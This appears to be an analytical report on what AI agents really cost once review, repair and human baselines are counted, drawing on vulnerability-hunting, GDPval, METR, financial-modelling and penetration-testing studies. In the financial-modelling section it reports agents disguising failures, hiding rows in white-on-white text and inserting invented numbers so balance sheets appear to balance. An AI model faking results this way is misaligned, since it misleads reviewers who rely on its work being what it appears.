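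Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much it helps to know where to look. Semgrep gave five models eight attempts each at the file that contained the OpenBSD flaw, and none of the 40 attempts produced a complete and correct answer. It then showed them only the function with the flaw, a small part of the file. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the flaw in all eight attempts on the whole file, but with the function alone it named the right place every time and explained at least two of the flaw's three parts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed either way.

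Semgrep concludes that conventional tools should pick out suspicious code before a language model reads it. Semgrep sells such tools, but the results support the advice. The results cannot show what the combined search would cost, because the function-level scores come only from functions with a flaw. In a real search, the model would also read all the functions without flaws around them and would falsely report flaws in some.

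An earlier experiment allows a rough estimate of how much more a model must read to find a flaw when it is given more code to search. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes giving OpenAI's o3 model part of the Linux operating system in which Heelan had already found a flaw by hand. The model had no tools and could only read the code. It found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs when given only the code for the relevant command, about 27,000 tokens, and in 1 of 100 when given the code for all the commands, about 100,000 tokens. The model therefore read about 340,000 tokens per success in the first test and 10 million in the second, about thirty times as many, though the second figure is uncertain because it rests on a single success.

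Most of that saving depended on Heelan knowing which command to show. Someone without that knowledge could have tried the commands one at a time, but 30 commands of similar length would again have taken about 10 million tokens. While reading the output of the wide search, Heelan also found a second, previously unreported flaw in the code for another command, which the narrow search could not have revealed.

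### The test by Irregular and Wiz

Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, written with the cloud security company Wiz, compares agents with and without a defined target. The two companies built ten practice websites, each with a flaw modelled on a real incident, and tested agents built on three leading models of 2025. An agent proved its success by retrieving a hidden code. The agents solved nine of the ten sites when given one at a time. Six of the nine cost less than $1 per success and the other three cost between $1 and $10, including failed attempts.

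The testers then gave the agents the web domain that hosted all the sites and told them to find what they could. The cost per success rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5, and the agents no longer solved all nine. They jumped from site to site and tested superficial problems instead of following up promising leads. The human tester, by contrast, had narrowed the search after finding something interesting.

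Even this broader test included hardly any search cost as the formula defines it, because every practice site had a flaw. It measured the cost of choosing poorly among vulnerable targets. If only one site in a thousand had been vulnerable, a success that cost $10 would have cost $10,000. The companies list rewards of $2,000 to $27,500 for the real flaws behind eight of the challenges, so at $10,000 per find, some kinds of flaw would still be worth looking for and others would not. Irregular says that mass scanning needs a different cost calculation.

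Press coverage gave the narrower result much more prominence. In *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business*, Goldman (2026) wrote that agents had done for under $50 what would cost close to $100,000 with human researchers, and concluded that "every exposed system becomes worth testing". The article mentions later that costs doubled in more realistic conditions. The human figure is close to the sum of the eight listed rewards, $92,300, which includes $12,000 for the one challenge that no agent solved. If the figure came from that sum, the comparison is uneven, because researchers who live on rewards need them to cover the days on which they find nothing, while the agents' costs were for attacking sites that the testers had already chosen and made vulnerable.

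Irregular and Wiz also describe a real investigation in which an agent had to work out how an intruder got into a company's server. The agent spent an hour and about 500 tool calls on the same three starting points (about five, according to Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans*) without finding the answer. A human investigator searched more widely and found the entry point in about five minutes, but had watched the agent fail and so knew where not to look. This is one case with a 2025 model, but it shows how a person who charges far more per hour can still cost less per find.

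### What an automatic crash detector saves

These searches produce far more failures than finds, and a person or a program has to tell them apart. For the OpenBSD and FFmpeg searches, Carlini and colleagues concentrated on errors in how a program uses its memory. A standard tool can detect these errors while the program runs, and the agent's report counts only if the tool confirms it. They had not yet seen a false report in FFmpeg, and when they sent the makers of Firefox 112 flaws found by Opus 4.6, all 112 proved real. Xiao and colleagues also had an automatic check, counting an attack only if it left the attacker with more money in the simulation, so nobody had to read the 2,847 unsuccessful transcripts.

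Dismissing false reports can cost as much as the tokens. Heelan had no such detector, and his narrow test gave 28 false reports and the eight correct ones. At that rate, a thousand runs would produce 280 false reports. If an expert paid $100 an hour needed 30 minutes to dismiss each one, the search would cost $14,000 more. All the OpenBSD runs together cost less than $20,000. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), which describes agents searching operating systems, device software and web applications, likewise found that narrow assignments and checks on the running program greatly reduced false reports.

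A detector does not reduce the number of scans that find nothing. It also does not reveal flaws that the agent overlooks, so a search with no confirmed crashes does not show that a program is safe. A crash does not show that a flaw is important, either. Carlini and colleagues used another run of the model to discard trivial findings, but the ratings still needed checking. In a wider search of open-source projects, Anthropic had reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, assess 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were high or critical. A flaw confirmed at that level therefore cost about 1.6 times as much as one the model had merely rated that way, excluding the reviewers' fees.

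No detector exists for some kinds of flaw. A login page that lets in the wrong person may run without crashing or misusing memory, because the flaw is that the program does something its designers did not intend. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview finds many such logic errors, but that without a detector they lose their near-perfect way of confirming them. The cost per find in OpenBSD is therefore a poor guide to the cost of finding logic errors, even with the same model at the same price per run.

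## Human time spent checking and repairing

When no automatic detector can tell a good result from a bad one, a person has to do it. Using an agent takes three kinds of human time. Specification time is the time a person spends explaining the task and supplying the files and background the agent needs. Review time is the time spent deciding whether the result is good enough to use. Repair time is the time spent correcting the result, or redoing the whole task if the result can't be corrected.

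The time a person spends specifying and reviewing a task limits the saving even if the agent never makes a mistake. Suppose a person needs H minutes to do a task alone, but with an agent spends P minutes specifying it, L minutes waiting and V minutes reviewing the result. The agent then makes the work at most H/(P + L + V) times faster. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, identifies this as a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that the slow parts of a job limit the speed of the whole. If a task takes eight hours by hand, and specifying and reviewing it take an hour, no agent can make it more than eight times faster.

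### GDPval with the review included

GDPval is OpenAI's set of office tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts compared models' work with a professional's on 220 of the tasks, without knowing which was which. At the launch, Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that leading models could do the tasks roughly a hundred times faster than professionals. The paper puts GPT-5 at 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper. These ratios compare the professional's time and pay with the time and price of generating one draft, whether or not the draft was usable.

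In an appendix, Patwardhan and colleagues calculate what happens when a professional reviews the draft first. A professional needs 404 minutes for the average task, worth $361 at median wages. Reviewing a draft takes 109 minutes and costs $86. The published ratios imply that GPT-5 writes a draft in about 4.5 minutes for about 76 cents. Experts preferred GPT-5's draft to the professional's work 39% of the time. The calculation counts those drafts as accepted and assumes that the professional does the task from scratch in the other 61% of cases. The expected time with one draft is therefore

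4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

which is 1.12 times faster than working alone. The professional could instead keep asking for new drafts until one is acceptable. That takes 1/0.39, or about 2.6, rounds of 113.5 minutes each, for a total of 291 minutes and a speedup of 1.39. If every first draft were acceptable, the task would still take 113.5 minutes, so the speedup could not exceed 3.6. Even instant drafts would raise that ceiling only to 3.7.

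| Way of working | Time per task | Times faster | Cost per task | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional alone | 404 min | 1 | $361 | 1 |
| GPT-5's draft, with no review | 4.5 min | 90 | $0.76 | 474 |
| One draft, reviewed, redone by hand if rejected | 360 min | 1.12 | $307 | 1.18 |
| New drafts until the reviewer accepts one | 291 min | 1.39 | $222 | 1.63 |
| Every first draft acceptable, but still reviewed | 113.5 min | 3.56 | $87 | 4.2 |

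The review accounts for more than 99% of the $87 in the last row. Halving the price of tokens would lower the $87 total by 38 cents.

The price of a draft can be misleading. In the paper's cost figures for four OpenAI models, the cheaper a model's drafts are, the worse the result once a person has to review them.

| Model | Drafts accepted | Times cheaper, no review | Times cheaper, one draft | Times cheaper, repeated drafts |
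|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

A number below one means that using the model costs more than not using it. Reviewing a draft takes 113.5 minutes, including the wait, and saves 404 minutes if the draft is acceptable. Using the model therefore saves time on average only if the chance of acceptance is above 113.5/404, or 28%. GPT-4o's acceptance rate is far below that, so asking it for more drafts loses more time on average.

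The 1.39 figure relies on the assumption that all tasks are equally hard. If GPT-5 had a 70% chance of producing an acceptable draft on half of them and an 8% chance on the other half, the average would still be 39%, but after one rejection the chance that the next draft was acceptable would be only about 23%. That is below the threshold, so the professional would do better to give up on the model after one try.

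Newer models do better. A 2026 conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues reports that the top model won or tied against the professionals roughly 74% of the time. If the reviewer accepted 74% of drafts, and drafting and review took as long as they did with GPT-5, one draft would make the work 1.85 times faster and repeated drafts would make it 2.6 times faster. Part of the rise from 39% may come from including ties, since the paper defines its 39% as outright wins. More recent figures are harder to use. The tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, have no GDPval score. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* covers current models but ranks them against each other, so it gives no acceptance rate against human work.

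### How firm the GDPval figures are

Several of the paper's assumptions are unfavorable to the model. A draft can lose to an experienced professional's work and still be usable. When other experts re-examined GPT-5's losing drafts, they rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, 23% as better than the human version, and most of the rest as acceptable but weaker. If only the bad and catastrophic drafts, about 18% of the total, need redoing, then having an expert review one draft from the model makes the work 2.2 times faster instead of 1.12 times.

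A rejected draft may also be quick to repair. Lijo assumes that a repair could take anywhere from no time to as long as redoing the whole task, and concludes that the speedup with one draft is between 1.12 and 3.56. In the conference version of the paper by Patwardhan and colleagues, experts marked down about 5% of all GPT-5 drafts for missing content, about 5% for broken formatting and about 2% for factual errors. A professional can probably correct broken formatting in much less than 404 minutes.

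The 109 minutes is uncertain too. It is the time experts took to compare two or more pieces of work on a task they had not seen before and justify their ranking, whereas an ordinary reviewer has only one piece to read. If review took half as long, the speedup with one draft would rise to 1.32 and the ceiling to 6.8. The calculation also assumes that nobody reviews the professional's work, although many firms would.

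Other assumptions favour the model. The tasks come with full instructions, and the formula leaves out the time spent writing them. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse. The average saving with one draft is 44 minutes, so a professional who needed 44 extra minutes to write good instructions would save nothing. A human colleague would need instructions too, but perhaps shorter ones. The formula also multiplies the average acceptance rate by the average task length, which overstates the saving because the models did best on short tasks, where an accepted draft saves the least time.

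Finally, the calculation assumes that the reviewer never accepts a bad draft. Experts who graded the same comparison agreed only 71% of the time, so the reviewer would accept some drafts that another expert would reject.

### The cost of errors that get through

Lijo's main argument is about these missed errors. He describes two analysts who use the same model to write a one-page brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against its sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other accepts the draft after reading it and finishes in six. The second analyst spends 28 minutes less but leaves both errors in the brief. If each error later takes up more than 14 minutes of someone's time, skipping the check loses more time than it saves.

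To make a fair comparison between ways of working, Lijo measures two quantities on the finished product: the time saved and the increase in the share of products with a defect. A defect is anything the person who ordered the work would send back. The break-even defect cost is the minutes saved per task divided by the extra defects per task. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks, this is 18/0.03 = 600 minutes. The tool is worth using as long as a defect takes less than ten hours to deal with.

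He applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them reached the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in its use took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. Measured by time alone, they saved 11.5 minutes each, or 30%, but they also gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred. The time saved is cancelled out if each extra wrong answer takes 47 minutes to put right.

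*Counting the Bandages* also models how long a sensible person should check a draft. The draft has a defect with probability q. If there is one, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and each further minute of checking is as likely to reveal it as the last. Repairing a defect takes R minutes, and missing it loses c minutes. Checking is worthwhile only if q is above κ/(c − R). With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, that threshold is 0.85%.

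When q is above the threshold, the best checking time is κ times the natural logarithm of q divided by the threshold. A worker whose drafts are wrong 20% of the time should check each for 15.8 minutes, and will then miss a defect in 0.85% of drafts. If the worker wrongly believes the error rate is only 2%, the formula gives 4.3 minutes, and the worker will miss a defect in 8.5% of drafts. The overconfident worker appears to save about 12 minutes per task, including repairs not made, but will lose about 46 minutes per task to the extra defects, a net loss of more than half an hour.

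In this model, as long as q stays above the threshold, a better AI agent speeds up the work but doesn't reduce the share of defects that get through. That share stays at 0.85% because the worker checks less when there are fewer errors.

This result depends heavily on the assumptions. Lijo assumes at most one important defect per draft, repairs that always work, and a worker who decides in advance how long to check. If the worker instead stops at the first defect, the share of drafts that get through with a defect is no longer quite constant. It is 0.84% when 2% of drafts start out wrong and 0.60% when 30% do. With other patterns of detection, the logarithmic rule fails altogether. The conclusion that overconfidence makes work look faster while making it worse is more robust. It held strictly in 11 of 12 simulated comparisons with other detection patterns, and in the twelfth overconfidence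 made no difference.

A more serious problem is that the worker in the model considers the full cost of a missed defect. In practice, that cost often falls on a client or another department, so a real employee may check less than the model recommends even if they estimate the error rate accurately. More time also doesn't always help. For example, a reviewer who does not know that a figure should exclude tax will miss the mistake however long they spend checking.

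Lijo tested some of this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs containing nine figures. The instructions counted each lookup in the source documents as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. In one test, 30% of the drafts contained a planted error. The reviewer let no errors through when it was told this rate. When it was told the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. By the instructions' figures, this saved 21 minutes of lookups per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors. The formula predicts gradual changes in effort, but in a related test 96% of reviews looked up either everything or nothing. The experiment covers one model on one kind of task and is not direct evidence about people.

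It also produced a case in which review was a waste. Apart from the planted errors, a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no mistakes in 140 briefs. Having Sonnet review Haiku's drafts cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and neither method let an error through. With 140 clean drafts, the true error rate is below 2.1% at 95% confidence, while checking every figure is worth the cost only if the error rate is above 4.5%, at the stated prices. A firm could reasonably stop reviewing at that point. Under the stricter threshold of 0.85%, it would first need about 350 checked drafts in a row without an error.

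### Software developers and maintainers

Experiments that time people until the work is finished avoid most of these assumptions, because the measured time includes specification, review and repair. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran such a study in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. METR's follow-up (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. For these developers, the cost ratio was therefore above one even before counting the cost of tokens.

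Lijo reanalysed the data and found that the result depends on how one averages. AI added 19% to the time for a typical task but 24% to total hours, which matter more to an employer. The interval around the 19% just includes zero under a more cautious method that allows for the small number of developers. The averages also don't show how much the effect may differ between tasks. The data are compatible with AI having helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%.

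The slowdown is a poor guide to current tools. METR began a second study in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, although both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these numbers unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for this reason, and those were the tasks where they expected AI to help most. METR also struggled to measure the hours of people who ran several agents at once. It concludes that AI probably sped developers up by early 2026, but it cannot tell from its data by how much.

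The early slowdown surprised many people because agents were already doing well on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automatic tests to check repairs to real programs. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines whether repairs that pass these tests would be accepted in practice. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written repairs without being told who or what had written them, along with 47 human repairs that their projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of the human repairs, so METR scaled the AI results to account for this. Even then, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI repairs that passed the tests.

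Dividing the token bill by the benchmark's success rate therefore underestimates the cost of a usable repair by about a factor of two, even before counting the maintainers' pay. Maintainers rejected some repairs for poor style and others because they broke something else or did not solve the problem. METR cautions that the agents had only one try, whereas a human developer can usually respond to comments and submit again. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may do better.

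Repairing a rejected result often takes less time than starting again. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), staff examined 15 pieces of work by an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and judged that none was ready to use. They estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to finish each one, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The original developers had needed about 78 minutes per task, so starting from the agent's work would save time only if understanding and reviewing it took less than the 36-minute difference. The repair estimates are rough guesses by people who had not written the original code. If repairing GDPval's rejected drafts also took 54% of the original time, the speedup for GPT-5 with one draft would be 1.6.

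Maintainers can also refuse to review changes. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examines proposed changes to open-source software that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI output. The maintainers closed most of these without comment or review. Submitting a change with an agent takes little effort, but somebody else has to spend time reading it, and they may save that time by rejecting good changes along with the bad.

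### Eighteen hours of financial modelling

Agents can save more on tasks that take longer by hand, but longer tasks can also go wrong in more places. In *FrontierFinance*, Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had agents and human experts build the spreadsheets that banks use to value companies and plan takeovers. On the ten tasks that experts graded, the humans took an average of 18.3 hours, compared with 0.97 hours for an agent built on GPT-5.4 and 0.71 for one built on Claude Opus 4.6. Across all 25 tasks, a run cost about $15 with GPT-5.4 and $16 with Opus 4.6.

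In running time alone, the agents were 19 and 26 times faster than the human experts. But grading took over 2.5 hours per task. If an ordinary review takes 2.5 hours, the maximum speedup falls to between five and six times. At an assumed $100 an hour, that review would cost $250, about 17 times the cost of running GPT-5.4.

The graders also noted which spreadsheets were so flawed that it would be quicker to start again. Two of GPT-5.4's ten were this flawed, as were six of Opus 4.6's and one of the humans'. The following estimate is the sum of the agent's time, 2.5 hours of review and 18.3 hours for each restart.

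| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's running time | 0.97 hours | 0.71 hours |
| Review | 2.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Restarts, averaged over all tasks | 3.66 hours | 10.98 hours |
| Total | 7.1 hours | 14.2 hours |
| Times faster than 18.3 hours | 2.6 | 1.3 |

The humans' work also needs review and an occasional restart. Counting this time for both humans and AI raises the speedups slightly, to 2.9 and 1.4. But the table leaves out repairs to the spreadsheets worth keeping, which Krumdick and colleagues did not time. The restart rates come from only ten tasks, so they could easily be twice as high or half as high in a larger test.

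Some of the errors were the kind that slow review. One agent could not set up a standard type of table, so it imitated the result with about 88 hidden rows labeled in white text on a white background. In other cases, agents made balance sheets balance by inserting invented numbers. A reviewer who only checks that the totals agree would pass such a spreadsheet. These errors are evidence against the assumption that every minute of checking is equally likely to reveal a defect.

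An AI reviewer would be cheaper than a human expert, but could not yet replace one on these tasks. Krumdick and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the spreadsheets using the experts' detailed marking scheme, and it consistently gave the agents higher marks than the experts did. Its marks had a correlation of 0.62 with the experts' marks when it used the scheme and 0.20 when it did not. Since review is the largest unavoidable part of the cost, a dependable AI reviewer would increase the maximum possible saving more than any improvement in the agents that write the drafts.

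### Attackers who skip the review

The objection that criminals don't need to do this checking and repair is often right. Unlike a bank that needs a correct spreadsheet, an attacker can let an agent try a thousand websites and ignore the failures. Nobody has to check the agent's work, because it either gets in or does not. The hacker Reuters described, for example, spent about $4 in tokens on each site and had more than a thousand others to try.

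Lijo wrote his threshold with office work in mind, but it also helps to show when the objection holds. If finding a fault in the agent's plan takes five minutes and repairing it takes ten, checking can save the attacker time only if a fault would waste more than 15 minutes, even if every plan is faulty. Someone who attacks many similar targets, stays anonymous and reveals nothing by failing will rarely lose that much. If a fault would waste a 40-hour week of work, checking saves time once more than about 0.2% of plans are faulty.

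Failure becomes expensive when the attacker wants one particular target and the defenders may notice. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and the attacker can go on until something works. If failures do no harm, success is certain in the end. If the defenders notice one failure in five and shut the attacker out, the chance of ever succeeding is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 36%

Human checking that doubled the success rate of each attempt would raise this to 56%. Whether that is worth an expert's time depends on the value of the target. If a failed attempt is noticed, it can also reveal a flaw that only the attacker knew about, and once the software's maker repairs that flaw, the attacker can no longer use it against any other target.

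An agent can require human time even when it succeeds. Someone who steals a large number of files has to find out whether they are worth anything, and an agent's claim to have found valuable data may be false. Some real attackers have kept human operators involved, and lawful testers have even more reason to do so because they are responsible for any damage. In one test of a university's network, people monitored the agents, but the published cost of the agents did not include the time people spent monitoring them.

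## What the human comparison should cost

The human side of a cost comparison depends on as many choices as the agent's side. A human baseline is the person, wage, hours and quality of work against which a study compares the AI. Whoever sets one has to decide:

- whether to count a worker's salary or the rate a client would pay
- which country's wages to use
- how expert the worker should be
- how well the worker already knows the system
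- whether to include the hours people spend on attempts that fail
- how good the finished work has to be

Some of these choices change the human cost several times over, which is enough to change which side is cheaper.

### Salary or billing rate

*LLMs as Hackers* (Happe, Kaplan and Cito, 2023) is an early example. It tested agents on 12 practice machines, each with one weakness that let an ordinary user gain an administrator's powers. For comparison, a penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems and report how) with seven years' experience worked on the same machines for an hour and solved nine. The final version of the paper uses July 2025 prices throughout.

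The job site Indeed put the average salary of a penetration tester at $53 an hour. Testing firms charge $100 to $300 an hour, and Happe and colleagues use $159, three times the salary. Dividing each rate by nine gives a human cost per success that includes time spent on the three machines the tester could not solve. The table also includes the two ends of the billing range and two versions of an agent built on GPT-4-Turbo. One version kept only a short summary of what it had learned, and the other reread a long record of its run at every step.

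| Worker | Machines solved | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with a short summary | 8 | $1.54 |
| Agent with a long record | 8 | $11.43 |
| Human at a $53 salary | 9 | $5.89 |
| Human billed at $100 | 9 | $11.11 |
| Human billed at $159 | 9 | $17.67 |
| Human billed at $300 | 9 | $33.33 |

The agent with a short summary is the cheapest in every case. The agent with a long record costs about twice as much as the tester does at salary, but less than the tester does at the $159 billing rate. Happe and colleagues conclude that this agent would suit a company that has to buy tests from outside, but not a testing firm that wants to replace its own staff. Whether it would suit a company that buys tests depends on the testing firm's prices, because a tester billed at $100 would cost 32 cents less per success than the agent.

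By the same division, the agent with a long record is cheaper only than testers who cost more than about $103 an hour, and the agent with a short summary is cheaper than those who cost more than about $14 an hour. Many countries have skilled workers who earn far less than $53 an hour, so using an American salary can make an agent seem cheaper than local workers when it isn't.

A single tester working for one hour is a weak baseline. On one machine, the tester recognised a password from an earlier machine, an advantage the agents did not have. Without that success, the human cost at the salary rate would be $6.63. The model is three years old, so the agent figures in the table are out of date, but anyone studying a current agent still has to choose between the two human rates.

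In a later paper, *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2025) let an agent attack a simulated company network in six runs of two hours each. They report an average cost of $17.47 per user account taken over and say that this "compares favourably" with a salary of $53.09 an hour. But comparing the two requires knowing how long a human would take per account on the same network, which their cost analysis doesn't give. A tester on that salary would be cheaper than the agent if they took less than about 20 minutes per account. At a billing rate of $300 an hour, they would have to take less than about three and a half minutes.

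The $17.47 is uncertain because it is the average of six ratios. The six runs cost $138.93 in total and made 11 account takeovers, which is $12.63 per takeover. Several runs took over the same accounts, so those 11 takeovers covered only five different accounts, at about $28 each.

### Ten professionals on a university network

The comparison Desmarais reported, $18 an hour against $60, is based on a much larger experiment. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professional testers and several agents look for flaws in a university's working network of about 8,000 machines. They also built a scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model gives tasks to other agents and a separate module checks their findings before submission.

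Lin and colleagues ran two versions of ARTEMIS for 16 hours each. The first used GPT-5 throughout and cost $291.47, or $18.21 an hour. The second used a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and cost $944.07, or $59 an hour. Findings earned points for severity and technical difficulty. Among the 15 people and agents that submitted findings, the $59-an-hour version came second, and nine of its 11 reports (82%) were valid. The $18-an-hour version came seventh, with six valid reports out of 11 (55%).

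The headline of Desmarais's article, *For €15 an hour, an AI agent outperforms human hackers, study shows*, combines the price of the cheaper version of ARTEMIS with the results of the more expensive one. The article does the same, reporting that ARTEMIS came second with 82% of its reports valid and that it costs $18 an hour. The version that beat nine of the ten professionals cost about as much per hour as a professional's salary, and the $18 version beat only five. The paper's abstract makes the mistake easy, since it reports the second place and then the price of "certain ARTEMIS variants" without saying that a different version came second.

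The $60 an hour comes from an average American salary of $125,034 a year, again from Indeed. But the ten professionals in the experiment each received a flat fee of $2,000 for about ten hours' work, or about $200 an hour, which is within the range that testing firms charge.

The agents ran for 16 hours, but Lin and colleagues scored only the first ten, to match the time the humans had. Dividing the cost of all 16 hours by the findings from the first ten makes the agents look too expensive. The last column of the table below instead uses the cost of ten hours for everyone, at hourly rates of $18.21, $59 and $60. This assumes that the agents spent money at a steady rate.

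| Worker | Valid findings | Cost per finding, full bill or fee | Cost per finding, ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, $18 version | 6 | $49 | $30 |
| ARTEMIS, $59 version | 9 | $105 | $66 |
| Top-ranked professional | 13 | $154 | $46 |
| Average professional | 6.9 | $290 | $87 |

Both agents cost less than the best human, based on what the researchers actually paid. If everyone is charged for ten hours and the humans receive only a salary, the $59 version is cheaper than the average professional but more expensive than the top-ranked one. The $18 version is the cheapest in both columns, but its advantage over the top professional is much smaller than in the headline. Combining the agent's full bill with the human's salary would even make the top professional, at $46, slightly cheaper than the $18 version, at $49.

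The $46 figure probably leaves out preparation. The top-ranked professional had studied the network from outside before the official start, which Lin and colleagues note sped up the later work. If that preparation took more than about four hours, the professional cost more per finding than the $59 version, even at a salary rate.

### Why an hourly rate misleads

ARTEMIS could follow several leads in an hour, with nearly three agents working at once on average and as many as eight at its peak, whereas a person mostly follows one. One professional noticed a promising server, moved on and never came back to it. By contrast, OpenAI's Codex, running the same GPT-5 as the $18 version of ARTEMIS, declared itself finished in under 20 minutes, so its hourly rate would be almost no guide to the value of hiring it for a day.

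Converting hourly rates to yearly ones makes the problem worse. Lin and colleagues calculate that the $18-an-hour version would cost $37,876 a year, but this assumes a person's 40-hour week. Running it continuously would cost about $160,000, more than a tester's salary, for more than four times as many hours of work. The extra hours would be worth paying for only if the network still had flaws for it to find.

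Cost per valid finding is a better measure, though it counts trivial and disastrous flaws equally. The $59 version found five critical flaws, the highest category of severity, and the $18 version found two. Only one of the top-ranked professional's 13 findings was critical, because that person ranked first mainly for technically difficult finds. If only critical flaws counted, ten hours' work would cost $91 per flaw with the cheaper agent, $118 with the more expensive one, $600 with the top-ranked professional and $150 with the second-best professional, who found four.

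The agents also found different flaws from the humans. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious weakness that both versions of ARTEMIS missed because reaching it required using a graphical interface. Both versions got into an old server that the professionals had given up on when their web browsers wouldn't load it. The professionals also differed among themselves, and most flaws appeared in only one or two people's reports. A client who replaced a person with an agent would therefore pay less but get a somewhat different service.

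### The people who watched the agents

A computer science student from the research team, trained for the task, watched the agents the whole time they ran and could shut them down. Someone from the university's IT department watched the network for signs of trouble. Lin and colleagues describe this monitoring as a precaution against unreliable agents on a network that people depended on, but they count only the cost of the models.

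If each of the two watchers cost $25 an hour, ten hours of watching would add $500, raising the cost per valid finding to about $114 for the $18 version and $121 for the $59 version. Both would then be more expensive than the average professional at salary, but still cheaper than the professionals at the fee they received. The university's staff also had to sort through the reports, including five invalid or duplicate ones from the $18 version and two from the $59 version.

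Jones (2025), however, writes in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* that agents can outperform professionals "at a fraction of the cost" and that ARTEMIS worked for ten hours "without human oversight". Jones was one of the study's lead researchers and wrote the article for Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security services. The claim about oversight is true if it means that nobody told the agent what to do next, but two people had the job of stopping it if necessary. A business that ran an agent on its own network might well want such people too. Leaving them out matters much less for estimates of what an attack costs, because an attacker would not want them.

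Lin and colleagues list several limits of their study. Most professional tests last one or two weeks rather than ten hours, and a longer test would probably have raised everyone's cost per finding as the easy flaws ran out. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed suspicious activity that they would normally have blocked. The sample was too small for statistical tests. Each version of ARTEMIS ran only once, and if the $59 version had found six valid flaws instead of nine, its ten-hour cost per finding would have been $98, above that of the average professional.

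### Newcomers and insiders

The testers at the university were outsiders, and people who already know a system can be much faster. METR's timings of human work show how large the difference can be. METR uses these timings to calculate the 50% time horizon, which is the length, in human working time, of tasks that an agent completes half the time. Other writers can convert the timings into costs by multiplying the hours by a wage, but METR did not design them for that.

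*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They had about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On the main set of tasks, they worked in the same computing environment as the agents. METR paid them a bonus for completing a task and another for doing it faster than the others.

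METR measured the length of each task from successful attempts only. On the main set of tasks, it kept 286 of about 460 attempts and discarded the rest, mostly because the person had failed. This makes sense for measuring how hard a task is, but an employer also pays for failures. If every discarded attempt was a failure and took as long as a success, the human cost per success would be 1.6 times the cost of a successful attempt. The true factor is probably smaller, because the bonuses encouraged people to give up early on a task that was going badly and start another.

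METR also averages completion times with the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than the ordinary average does. If one person finishes a task in an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, but an employer pays for an average of two and a half hours per person. Both choices make the human look cheaper than in a real budget.

Unfamiliarity has the opposite effect, and it can be far larger. Kwa and colleagues compared how long maintainers and outside contractors spent on five recent problems from METR's own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. On one problem, a maintainer took five minutes and a contractor took 81, and both produced work that was ready to use. On another, the maintainer took 20 minutes and the contractor took 113, and the contractor's version still needed changes.

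Assuming the contractor and the maintainer are both paid $100 an hour, the first problem would cost $135 with the contractor and $8.33 with the maintainer. An agent that solved it for $20 would be almost seven times cheaper than the contractor but more than twice as expensive as the maintainer.

Outsiders spend much of their time learning things that insiders already know. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, says that its timings probably overstate how long an expert would take. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer, rather than for someone who knows the project well.

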